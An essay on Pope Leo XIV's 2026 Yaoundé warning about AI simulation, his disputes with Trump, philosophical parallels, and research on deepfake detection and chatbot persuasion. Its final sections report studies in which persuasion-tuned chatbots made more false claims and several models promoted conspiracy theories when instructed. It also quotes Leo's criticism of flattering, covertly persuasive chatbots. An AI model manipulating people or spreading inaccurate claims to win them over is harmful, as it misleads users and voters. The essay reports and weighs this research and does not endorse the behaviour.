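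The passage is also closely tied to the text around it. Leo introduced it with "This is all the more true", which refers back to his point about demanding education. The next paragraph begins "It is precisely in this sphere" and goes on to the duties of a Catholic university. Anyone who added the passage after 12 April would have had to rewrite the text on both sides of it. A late addition of a single sentence is more plausible. The obvious candidate is the sentence AFP quoted about reality giving way to its simulation, which is missing from the official English text. But that sentence does not point to Trump either, and it resembles a message Leo had published in January.

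Leo was worried about artificial stand-ins for people, himself included, well before the dispute. In an interview on 30 July 2025, he rejected a proposal for an AI version of the pope that could hold virtual audiences. He said the pope was "high on the list" of people who should not have an avatar, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI*. AFP acknowledged in its own story that he had called for caution on AI several times since his election.

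The Vatican normally prepares papal speeches ahead of time and gives journalists embargoed copies. The Yaoundé address quotes many earlier Church documents, so Leo is unlikely to have written it on the plane. The Vatican probably drafted it alongside the Bamenda talk, in which case it existed about a week before the picture, but neither Leo nor the Vatican has publicly said when it was written. A dated draft or a statement from someone who helped write it would settle the matter.

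Leo was almost certainly answering Trump when he spoke about AI five months after the Yaoundé speech. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that fears about the technology's danger to humanity were a "hoax". On 28 September, on a flight home from France, reporters asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. He said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously, and added, "I don't think that that is fake news, as some have said," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). He did not name Trump, but he was responding to a question within days of Trump's speech, and he rejected Trump's position using one of Trump's favorite phrases. The Yaoundé speech has none of these signs.

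The Associated Press drew a similar distinction. Its report, published by ABC News as *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), called AI "another area of disagreement" between the two men and said their back-and-forth in April had been over Iran. If the Yaoundé speech had openly attacked Trump's use of AI, the disagreement would already have been five months old.

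So Leo most likely planned the speech because he cared about the subject, and it happened to come in a week when Trump had provided a vivid example of AI imagery. People can still apply the warning to that picture, even if Leo didn't write it about Trump. It was about a habit that, according to Leo, could affect anyone who spends enough time in the environments he described.

### Relations since April

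Leo and Trump have been more polite to each other since the spring, but they disagree about more things. Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May and presented it that month beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. PBS (2026) noted that Anthropic was in a legal battle with the Trump administration at the time. According to the Associated Press, the Vatican was trying to get Silicon Valley to think about the harm AI can do to people, which is a more plausible reason for choosing Olah than another jab at the president.

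Trump apparently attacked Leo again in June, judging by the headline of Crux's *Trump’s latest attack on Leo XIV isn’t really about the pope* (2026). On 4 July, American Independence Day, the US ambassador to the Holy See, Brian Burch, hosted the pope for dinner at his residence. Burch afterwards told Italian media that Trump and Leo had things in common as well as differences. The Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress reported this skeptically in *US-Botschafter behauptet Gemeinsamkeiten zwischen Trump und Papst*, presenting it as an attempt to recast the whole dispute after the fact.

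Two new disagreements followed within a week in September. After Trump barred several news organizations from the White House, Leo stressed the importance of good reporting. On 25 September, Fehlmann (2026) described this in *Nach Medienkrach im Weissen Haus* as the pope needling Trump again. Three days later, Leo made the "fake news" remark. On the same flight, he said that he was not in "panic mode" about AI and slept at night, but that closing one's eyes to the risks was not the most responsible approach.

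By the autumn, Leo and Trump had clashed over several issues besides Iran and AI. Leo had condemned the "inhuman treatment" of migrants in the United States, and the Vatican had declined to join Trump's "Board of Peace" for Gaza. Hale (2026), who writes a newsletter about the pope and US politics, also lists a Pentagon plan to livestream an execution among the disputes. In a post on 12 October, Hale noted that Trump and Leo had not met or spoken in the 522 days since the pope's election, and that Trump had said in April that a meeting was "not necessary". Hale also criticized Trump and Vance for saying nothing while other leaders sent the pope good wishes before his lung surgery.

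The silence ended two days later. Surgeons removed part of Leo's right lung on Tuesday 13 October, and the Vatican announced that he had lung cancer. On Wednesday Trump told reporters in Arizona, "I want to see Pope Leo get well," according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he hopes Pope Leo will 'get better fast'* (2026). America Magazine's *Trump sends Pope Leo 'get well' wishes following cancer diagnosis* (2026) reported that he also sent his "love". These kind words were about Leo's illness and did not address any of the disputes.

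On 27 October Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's equivalent of a foreign minister, said that a papal visit to the United States was "very likely" in the not-too-distant future. Glatz (2026) reported in *Election cycle will influence when pope heads to US* that elections would affect the timing. The Vatican has reason to be careful, since Leo is a US citizen with a vote. Three days after the November midterms, Schlegelmilch (2026) observed in *A pope, his bishops, and a rift with Trump* that a pope who criticizes his president and casts his own ballot would have been unthinkable not long ago.

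Leo has kept to the position he took in April. Flying back from Peru on 16 November, he told journalists that the message he brings wherever he goes "is not political", and complained that in some countries people try to push him to the right or to the left. He was speaking mainly about his meeting with Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, whom admirers and critics often compare with Trump. He had talked to Milei about *Magnifica Humanitas* and encouraged him to pay more attention to people in need. Altieri (2026), in *Will Leo XIV visit the US next year?*, saw the meeting as a hint of how Leo might approach Trump. When the article appeared on 22 November, it was still not known whether Leo would visit the US the following year.

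## What does it mean for simulation to replace reality?

Readers have to judge Leo's warning as a general argument, because he was probably not responding to one particular picture. He started with software that imitates human contact, moved to a loss of judgment and ended with violence. Researchers can test some of these steps, while others depend on what Catholics believe about God and the human person. The phrase about simulation gradually replacing reality comes from a sentence reported by AFP whose source has not been traced, but Leo made much the same case in the official text without that phrase.

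### The argument in eight steps

The table follows the order of Leo's two paragraphs on AI and simulation in the official English text, *Meeting with university students and staff* (2026), though he did not number his points.

| Step | Leo's claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designers build digital settings to persuade people. | Fact, about design and motives |
| 2 | They optimize interaction until meeting a real person seems unnecessary. | Fact, about design and behavior |
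| 3 | The other person's difference disappears, and relationships shrink to useful replies. | Mainly moral: people deserve more than this |
| 4 | Simulation becomes normal. | Fact, about how common it is |
| 5 | Discernment weakens. | Fact as regards telling true from false; moral and theological as regards good and evil |
| 6 | Social ties close in on themselves and form bubbles. | Fact |
| 7 | People feel threatened by anyone different and get out of the habit of meeting and talking. | Fact |
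| 8 | Polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread. | Fact |

Most of Leo's argument can be tested against evidence, which is unusual for a passage in a religious address. But he gave no evidence in Yaoundé, and some steps in the argument need more support than he gave them.

Leo introduced simulation with the word "when" and did not say whether it had already become the norm, or how anyone would know. Becoming the norm might mean that most people talk to chatbots every day, or that they no longer mind whether they are talking to one. The rest of his paragraph uses "we" and the present tense, so he probably thought the process had begun.

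Leo did not explain why weaker discernment would lead to closed social ties. Someone can be a poor judge of videos and still have a wide circle of friends. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the last months of Francis's papacy, offers a possible reason. It describes the search for truth as something people do together, by telling one another what they have found or think they have found. On that view, people maintain their judgment by talking to others who see things differently. If they do this less, their judgment gets worse, which makes it even harder to talk to people who disagree. Leo's phrase "self-referential circuits" fits this loop better than it fits a one-way chain of causes.

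Bubbles can also form without simulation. A ranked feed can surround someone with like-minded people who are real and mean what they write. So evidence of bubbles on social media would not by itself support Leo's claim that simulation produces them.

The moral claim is also partly independent of the factual ones. Even if researchers showed that chatbots have no effect on political hatred, Leo could hold that a stream of convenient replies is a poor substitute for another human being. An atheist who rejects the idea of conscience as the place where people hear God could still accept nearly every other step in the argument.

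### Being wrong and no longer caring

Leo ended the argument by contrasting "the risk of error" with a change in people's relationship with truth.

Suppose two cousins in Douala, Grace and Paul, each receive an AI-generated video that seems to show soldiers burning a market in the Northwest. Grace believes it and forwards it to her friends. The next morning a local reporter shows that the market is still standing, so Grace deletes the video and tells her friends it was fake. She held one false belief for a day and gave it up when she saw evidence against it.

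Paul hears the same correction and shrugs. He says soldiers have burned villages, so the video might as well be true. A week later he sees a genuine recording of separatists attacking a school and calls it fake because it hurts the side he supports. He hasn't checked either video and sees no reason to.

Grace ran the risk of error, whereas Paul's relationship with truth has changed, because he no longer asks what happened before he decides what to believe. A fact-check or a "made with AI" label can help Grace, but Paul will accept it only when it suits him.

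Paul does not necessarily hold more false beliefs than Grace. He never quite believed the market video, and if both of them were shown twenty clips, he might catch more of the fakes because he calls most things fake. He would also reject more of the real ones. A test that counted only the fakes they caught would make him look more discerning than Grace.

His attitude also differs from caution. A third cousin who can't check the video might decide neither to believe it nor to pass it on. She still wants to know what happened in the market, and she would change her mind if someone found out.

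The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* had described Paul's condition across a whole society. It warned that when people become indifferent to the truth, groups construct their own versions of the facts and the ties between them weaken. It added that deepfakes make this worse by leading people to "question everything". Nobody needs to be religious to worry about these consequences, since courts and elections depend on people who care what happened.

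Catholics have a further reason for concern, because the same note quotes John Paul II's teaching that "the desire for truth is part of human nature itself". If so, Paul has lost touch with something that makes him human, even if no one is ever harmed as a result. The teaching also gives Leo a reason for hope, because a feed or a chatbot can weaken an inborn desire but presumably can't remove it. He told a conference of news agencies in October 2025 that people "are not destined" to live in a world where truth and fiction are indistinguishable.

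### Why Leo spoke of a relationship

The two authors Leo quoted early in the address, Newman and Francis, help to explain his odd-sounding phrase about a "relationship" with truth.

Leo quoted Newman as writing that all true principles "run over with God". In *The Idea of a University*, Newman wrote "run over with it", where "it" is the fact of God's existence. The change may have come from a translation, and it makes the line sound more devotional than it is. Newman was arguing that a university that claims to teach all knowledge can't leave theology out, because if God exists, that fact bears on every other fact. He was attacking people who treated religion as a matter of feeling.

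In the next lecture, Newman described everything that exists as "one large system or complex fact", too big for the mind to take in at a glance. People have to view it from one side and then another, as they would a huge building, and each science records a partial view. On this account, knowing the truth is a long activity rather than a stock of correct answers, so someone who stops inquiring loses more than a few facts.

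Leo quoted a passage on how faith helps science from section 34 of Francis's encyclical *Lumen Fidei* (2013). The half of that section he left out is closer to his argument about simulation. In it, Francis complained that people now often reduce truth to the individual's "subjective authenticity", valid for one life only. He wrote that truth can reach beyond the individual if it is "disclosed in personal encounter with the Other and with others", and that it leads to humility because nobody owns it. Leo also closed the Yaoundé address on humility. Whoever chose the quotation had Francis's lines on the same page, but it is not certain that Leo had them in mind.

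The passage Leo quoted on a "culture of encounter" comes from the Vatican's *Veritatis Gaudium*. In it, Francis borrowed a play on words from Benedict XVI: truth is *logos*, Greek for word or reason, and it creates *dia-logos*, or dialogue.

If people come to the truth partly by meeting one another, then a technology that makes meeting seem unnecessary damages their relationship with truth, so even a chatbot that never made a factual mistake would worry Leo. This sets the argument apart from most complaints about misinformation. It is also the part that a secular reader is most likely to reject, because plenty of people have learned true things alone with a book.

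### What Leo had already said, and what was new

*Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican issued on 28 January 2025, contains several of the ideas that Leo later joined together. It warns that children who get used to chatbots may start to treat human relationships as transactions and see teachers as "mere dispensers of information", which is close to Leo's "functional responses". It says that AI can only simulate human relationships, and that people who replace them with AI risk ending up with "a lifeless image", an allusion to the Bible's condemnation of idols. Its section on deepfakes predicts that "polarization and conflict will only grow". The document therefore connected AI with conflict more than a year before Yaoundé, but through fake media and lost trust, and it discussed loneliness and artificial company in a separate section.

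Leo took up the theme soon after his election. When he turned down the AI pope in July 2025, he said that such things create "a fake world and then you wonder, what is the truth?" In the same interview, he said that life makes sense because of "human beings and encounter". Catholic News Service reported that his main concerns about AI at that point were human dignity and jobs.

He was more political in *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the MINDS International Association* (2025), his speech to news agencies that October. He said that people who consume news often mistake "the authentic for the artificial". He asked who controls the algorithms and for what purposes, and warned of those who use lies to divide and rule people. These remarks describe deliberate manipulation, and AFP later presented the Yaoundé speech the same way in its first line.

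On 5 December 2025, Leo addressed researchers from Catholic universities who had studied AI. *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025) lists discernment and personal relationships among the things AI affects, and he feared for humanity's "openness to truth and beauty". He said that access to large amounts of data is different from the ability to find meaning in it. He didn't mention polarization or violence, but he was already worried about the weakening of judgment that, in his Yaoundé warning, leads to them.

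Leo connected lost truth to conflict a month later, in a speech that was not about AI. He told ambassadors on 9 January that words were losing their connection to reality, and that reality was becoming "debatable and ultimately incommunicable". He recalled Augustine's remark that two people without a common language understand each other less well than a man and his dog. He argued that people need clear words again to prevent conflicts. In *Audience with Members of the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See* (2026), he blamed ambiguity, language used as a weapon and what he called a new "Orwellian-style language" in the West, so he evidently thought people could lose a shared reality even without computers.

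The fullest earlier version is *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Leo's message of 24 January 2026 for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, which is more specific than the Yaoundé speech. Leo named large language models and described chatbots as "excessively 'affectionate'" and good at covert persuasion because they keep adjusting to the user. He warned that people who replace human relationships with these systems build "a world of mirrors" in which everything resembles them, and so miss the chance to meet others who are different. He also complained that a handful of companies control the technology.

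In that message, though, Leo blamed the bubbles on social media algorithms, which reward quick emotion because holding people's attention makes money. They group users into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage" and increase polarization. Chatbots make the problem worse when people treat them as all-knowing friends.

In Yaoundé, Leo combined these accounts into a single sequence. He no longer treated feeds as a separate cause, and attributed the bubbles to simulation and the weaker judgment it produces. He also added fear of anyone who is different and ended the sequence with violence, whereas in January he had ended with polarization and damage to the "social, cultural and political fabric". He mentioned rare earths just before the AI passage, which added a physical harm to the account. *Antiqua et Nova* had covered the energy and water that AI consumes.

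Leo's main additions were the violent ending and the way he connected the ideas. The result is easier to remember than the January message but harder to defend. The account of ranked feeds includes a mechanism and a commercial motive. When Leo treated ranked feeds as part of simulation, he lost that detail and attributed to one cause effects that probably have several.

### Plato, Arendt and Baudrillard

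Worries about people who live among substitutes for reality go back at least to Plato. In Book VII of the *Republic*, prisoners have been chained in a cave since childhood, facing a wall. Behind them, people carry objects past a fire, so the prisoners see only moving shadows and take them for the real world. One prisoner gets free, climbs painfully into the sunlight and comes back to tell the others, who think the journey has ruined his eyes.

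Plato's prisoners give prizes to whoever best predicts which shadow will come next. This is very close to Leo's warning that people will mistake "passive adaptation to dominant paradigms" for competence. Both men also thought a demanding education was the way out.

Plato and Leo disagreed about where reality is. For Plato it lies above the world of the senses, so the bodies we see and touch are a kind of shadow. Leo located it in "persons in the flesh" and in a creation that has "a body, a breath". A documented path from the Platonic tradition to Catholic teaching runs through Augustine, the patron of Leo's order. Francis recalled in *Lumen Fidei* that Augustine accepted the Greek philosophy of light, but that the turning point in his life came when he heard a voice. Augustine kept that philosophy and joined it to a person who speaks. Leo differs from Plato in much the same way, though in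 Yaoundé he did not mention Plato's cave.

Hannah Arendt, the German-born political thinker who fled the Nazis, is the only one of the three with a documented link to Leo's statements on AI. In his October speech to the news agencies, Leo quoted her description of the ideal subject of totalitarian rule from *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. She wrote that this subject is someone for whom the distinction between fact and fiction no longer exists, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist. Paul, the cousin who shrugs, is becoming such a person. The quotation shows that Leo knew the idea six months before Yaoundé, but not that he was thinking of Arendt when he prepared his speech there.

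Her later essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) argues that consistent lying "pulls the ground from under our feet" and provides no other ground to stand on. People lose their sense of direction rather than coming to believe the lies, because a lie can take a thousand forms and liars keep changing theirs. She also thought that universities are among the few places where truth is protected from power, and that the humanities matter more to politics than the technical subjects do, since they guard and interpret the factual record. Leo takes a similar view in calling for a "humanistic formation" in the age of AI.

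But Arendt thought of truth-telling as solitary. The scientist, the judge and the reporter have to stand apart from the community and lose their authority if they join its struggles, whereas Leo wanted a "fraternity in knowledge". She was also thinking of rulers who lie, while Leo described people drifting away from the truth without anyone forcing them. And she was more confident than he was that reality prevails in the end. Persuasion and violence "can destroy truth, but they cannot replace it", she wrote, because images lack the stubbornness of facts. If she was right, simulation can crowd reality out of people's lives for a time but can't take its place.

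The word "simulation" suggests Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist who made it famous. In *Simulacra and Simulations*, he defined it as the production, from models, of "a real without origin or reality". He reversed an old fable about an empire whose mapmakers draw a map as large as the territory. In our time, he wrote, the map comes first and produces the territory. A virtual influencer who has never existed fits his definition neatly, but a deepfake of President Biya does not, because it has an original.

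Leo used "simulation" more loosely than Baudrillard did. In his account, a simulation always stands in for something real, such as a friend or an event. The two are most alike in how they describe what remains after the replacement. Baudrillard called the simulated real "nothing more than operational", and Leo spoke of "functional responses". According to a summary by the Vatican Information Service (2013), Francis had complained that year of a culture that accepts only truth that "works".

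Leo and Baudrillard disagree about whether people can return to reality. Leo told the students that they were real persons and sent them back to one another. Baudrillard thought that the difference between signs and reality had itself collapsed, which leaves nothing to return to. He wrote that Western faith had wagered that signs could stand for meaning and that God guaranteed the exchange, and he then asked what happens if God too can be simulated. Leo's position depends on that guarantee, which he believes in. Nothing in the speech shows that he or his drafters had read Baudrillard, and the word "simulation" is common enough in discussions of AI to have reached them in other ways.

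### Are virtual things less real?

The philosopher David Chalmers would object to the speech's central contrast between simulation and reality. In *Reality+* (2022), he argued that virtual reality is genuine reality. In his view, virtual objects are real digital objects, made of bits instead of atoms, and they have real effects. People who meet in a virtual world have real conversations and can live meaningful lives there.

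Leo can grant most of this. A conversation with a chatbot does take place, and the software exists. The important question is whether they are what they appear to be, and Chalmers allowed for that question too. A virtual calculator counts as a real one because it can add, but a virtual kitten is not a real kitten. A virtual friend seems more like the kitten, because a friend is someone who cares how you are. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican denied that any AI application can feel empathy, partly because AI has no body.

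That denial is open to challenge, since Chalmers and others take seriously the possibility that future AI systems will be conscious. Leo has a reply that doesn't depend on whether they are. A friend can be busy, disagree or want something in return. A company that trains its product to keep users happy has a reason to remove those qualities. Without them, the product lacks the independence of another person, which is what Leo meant by otherness. The reply would fail against an AI companion that had a life of its own and could refuse its user.

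### Have people worried about this before?

People have raised similar alarms about nearly every new medium. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing gives people the appearance of wisdom without the reality. In the early 1960s the American historian Daniel Boorstin warned that television and advertising were filling public life with "pseudo-events", staged only to be reported, and that Americans were coming to live inside their illusions. The Church's own record on new media is poor. It responded to the printing press with an index of forbidden books that it maintained until 1966, and in 1936 Pius XI devoted much of an encyclical to the dangers of cinema. Civilization survived print, film and television, so perhaps Leo's alarm is another of the same kind.

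Survival doesn't rule out harm, though. Printers spread witch-hunting manuals and sectarian pamphlets as well as science, and it took generations to develop the editing, libraries and journals that help readers tell good books from bad. The people who worried about print were right that it could do harm, even if they were wrong to want less of it.

Unlike writing or television, a chatbot answers questions and adapts its answers to the person asking. Plato's Socrates complained that a written text, when questioned, only repeats the same words. Television couldn't answer either, and it showed everyone in the country the same program. Leo's January complaint about "continuous optimization of personalized interaction" could not have applied to a book. This difference makes AI a new case, but it doesn't make it a worse one. The long list of earlier alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence before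 believing that a new medium will lead to violence.

### What about people who have no one to meet?

Leo's praise of encounter "in the flesh" may sound hollow to someone who can't leave the house. Video calls connect patients with distant doctors and migrants with their parents. In Cameroon the war has displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and for many families a phone is the only way to stay in touch. Leo seems to overlook these people when he sets digital environments against real encounters.

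The best answer is that a call to one's mother is mediated contact with a person, while Leo was warning about contact that makes the person unnecessary. The Vatican had already made this distinction in *Antiqua et Nova*. It welcomed AI that helps people form "genuine connections", and saw promise in tools that bring medical care to the "isolated or marginalized". It objected to leaving patients with a machine instead of a nurse or doctor, which it thought would worsen the loneliness of illness. A sentence making this distinction would have improved the Yaoundé text.

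A harder case is an elderly widower whose children have emigrated and who talks to a chatbot every evening. Nobody is offering him human company, so his alternative to the chatbot is silence. It is hard to see what he loses by these conversations unless they make him less likely to look for people, and whether they do is an empirical question.

Leo's argument works better as a warning to everyone around the old man than to the man himself. If a cheap substitute keeps him content, his relatives may call less often and the parish may stop sending visitors. Simulation would then have become the norm through other people's decisions. That risk is a reason to keep visiting him, but not to take the chatbot away.

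## Does AI make it harder to tell what is true?

AI has made it harder to tell whether a voice, picture or video is real. Its effect on what people believe is more mixed, because the same chatbot can talk people into a falsehood or out of one. Leo made the larger claim that people's judgment itself weakens once simulation is normal, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Can people spot a fake?

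In most detection tests, researchers show people a mix of genuine and AI-made items, ask which are which, and compare their scores with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones in sets of 20. They got 54% right and improved little with repeated attempts. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so the result doesn't measure how well people judge the pictures they normally see. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognized 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, depending largely on whether the software had left an obvious mistake. Real photographs rarely contain anything that proves they are real, so it is hard for anyone to identify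 all of them correctly.

Video is now at least as hard to judge. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested untrained viewers on 18 real clips and 18 AI clips made in three ways. Viewers did worst on clips generated entirely from a written description and best on clips animated from a still picture.

Someone like Paul, the cousin who calls most things fake, would score well if judged only on the fakes. A better measure is how much more often people say "AI" about a fake than about a real item. The table gives this measure for the two studies that report both figures and for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), which tested people on images before and after showing them a few examples.

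| Test | Fakes called AI | Real items called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video made from a written description (*Synthetic Realities*) | 43% | 36% | 7 points |
| Real video that AI extended beyond its frame (same study) | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| Video animated from a still picture (same study) | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
| Images (*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*) | 76% | 26% | 50 points |
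| Images, before examples (*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*) | 42% | 22% | 20 points |
| Images, after examples (same study) | 56% | 18% | 38 points |

The first row is the most worrying. Viewers were only slightly more likely to label a clip "AI" when it was wholly artificial than when it was real, and they mislabeled more than a third of the real footage. They were especially likely to mistake real nature scenes for AI.

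AI-generated voices are also hard to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that in about four out of five comparisons, listeners thought a cloned voice and the original belonged to the same person. They recognized only about 60% of the cloned voices as artificial. For text, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites 2024 research in which people in several countries often found AI-written samples nearly indistinguishable from human ones.

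These results show that the fakes are good, but not that people have become worse at judging. People could miss more fakes because the fakes have improved. To test Leo's claim, researchers would have to follow people over several years and compare those who spend a lot of time with AI-made material and those who spend little. Each detection study above tested people at one point in time with its own set of images, so comparing the studies can't reveal a trend.

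### Do training and labels help?

Training helps in some cases. In the image study, showing people a few examples nearly doubled the difference in how they judged fakes and real items, from 20 points to 38. They caught more fakes and wrongly rejected fewer real photographs, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

Training on voices has been less successful. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial voices after brief training, but the listeners still couldn't tell which was which. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to train people on faces have had mixed results. In their experiments, 283 people with an exceptional memory for faces were better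 at spotting artificial ones than 381 ordinary participants, which can help a police force choose staff but is not much help to other people.

Confidence may be a problem in its own right. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of AI-made and human-made videos about health, the environment and entertainment. As the title suggests, people who overestimated their ability to tell the videos apart tended to be more willing to share them. This is only a correlation, and people who share a lot may simply be confident about everything.

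Labels can work when they tell viewers that an event didn't happen. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested labels on fake clips of Joe Biden, including one in which he seemed to say that you sometimes have to lie to win elections. The labels helped most with viewers who disliked Biden, although those viewers had the most reason to want the clips to be real.

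So far, researchers haven't found that merely labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. This makes sense, because an argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it.

### How chatbots change minds

A chatbot can mislead people by arguing with them, even without fake images. Leo warned of digital settings "structured to persuade", and two large studies from December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade people when instructed to.

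*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. In a follow-up a month later for one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

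In a *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues studied candidates instead of issues. About two months before the 2024 US election, they had 2,306 Americans chat for roughly six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, though Smithsonian magazine puts that figure at more than two. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

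In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They report that about a third of the chatbots' effect on Americans' views of candidates remained a month later. But the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

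The effect seems to come mainly from the quantity of information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Storytelling and appeals to moral values persuaded people less than plain facts did.

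In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by pitting AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI won by 4.6 points. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. That supports the explanation, although the researchers don't know why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. People may also assume that someone who makes many claims has a good case.

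All these participants had signed up for a study, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Outside a study, many people would close the chat window after a minute. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later.

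### Are persuasive chatbots less truthful?

In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, though not because false claims were more persuasive. When told to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the most persuasive combinations of settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

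The researchers also told one model to make things up. It produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, told Science News, "It’s not like lies are more compelling than truth." Rand thinks a bot that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones.

In all three countries in the Lin study, bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than bots supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every bot to stick to the facts.

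The most troubling result of the debating study is that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with people's sense that their partner had lied or invented things (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These results are better evidence for Leo's worry than any test with pictures, because they concern whole arguments. But they apply to human persuaders as well as to AI, so they probably reflect an old limit on what anyone can check during a conversation. AI makes that limit matter more because it can produce many claims quickly.

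### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. This weakened their belief more than expected, by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments. Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the test on 2,193 American adults and tried to find out why it works. Participants described a theory, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked with the AI and rated it again. In the second experiment, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started out thinking their theory was true, 23% ended up thinking it was false. Most of the others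 still believed it, but less firmly.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they called the exchange a debate and when they made the AI's answers much shorter. A single message tailored to the person's reasons still had about 79% of the effect. Only one change weakened the effect greatly. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version of that experiment.

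Talking with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when the theories are new and few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one in the days after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They included 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views, respectively. A conversation with AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, while a fact sheet had a much smaller effect. After the Trump shooting the AI had few facts to use, so it asked more questions and more often urged people to wait for evidence. The evidence on lasting benefits was mixed. After the Kirk experiment, the main analysis found no effect on beliefs about a later shooting,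 but participants scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later.

These results are hard to reconcile with Leo's warning. Arguing with a chatbot is a simulated encounter by his standards, yet the chatbot made people's beliefs more accurate by giving them reasons. They plainly still cared about evidence, including many whose theories mattered a great deal to them.

But chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the AI to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had about the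 same effect. People also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with a suspicion they already partly held.

When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. It could still mislead people somewhat by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion. AI fact-checking also helped: when a second AI conversation corrected the false claims after the first experiment, belief in the conspiracies fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment. This is encouraging, but the researchers arranged for the correction to come immediately, and people who hear the same false claims at home may never get one.

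The company that makes the chatbot therefore has a lot of influence over the outcome. When the researchers tested four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and often argued against them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted them when instructed to.

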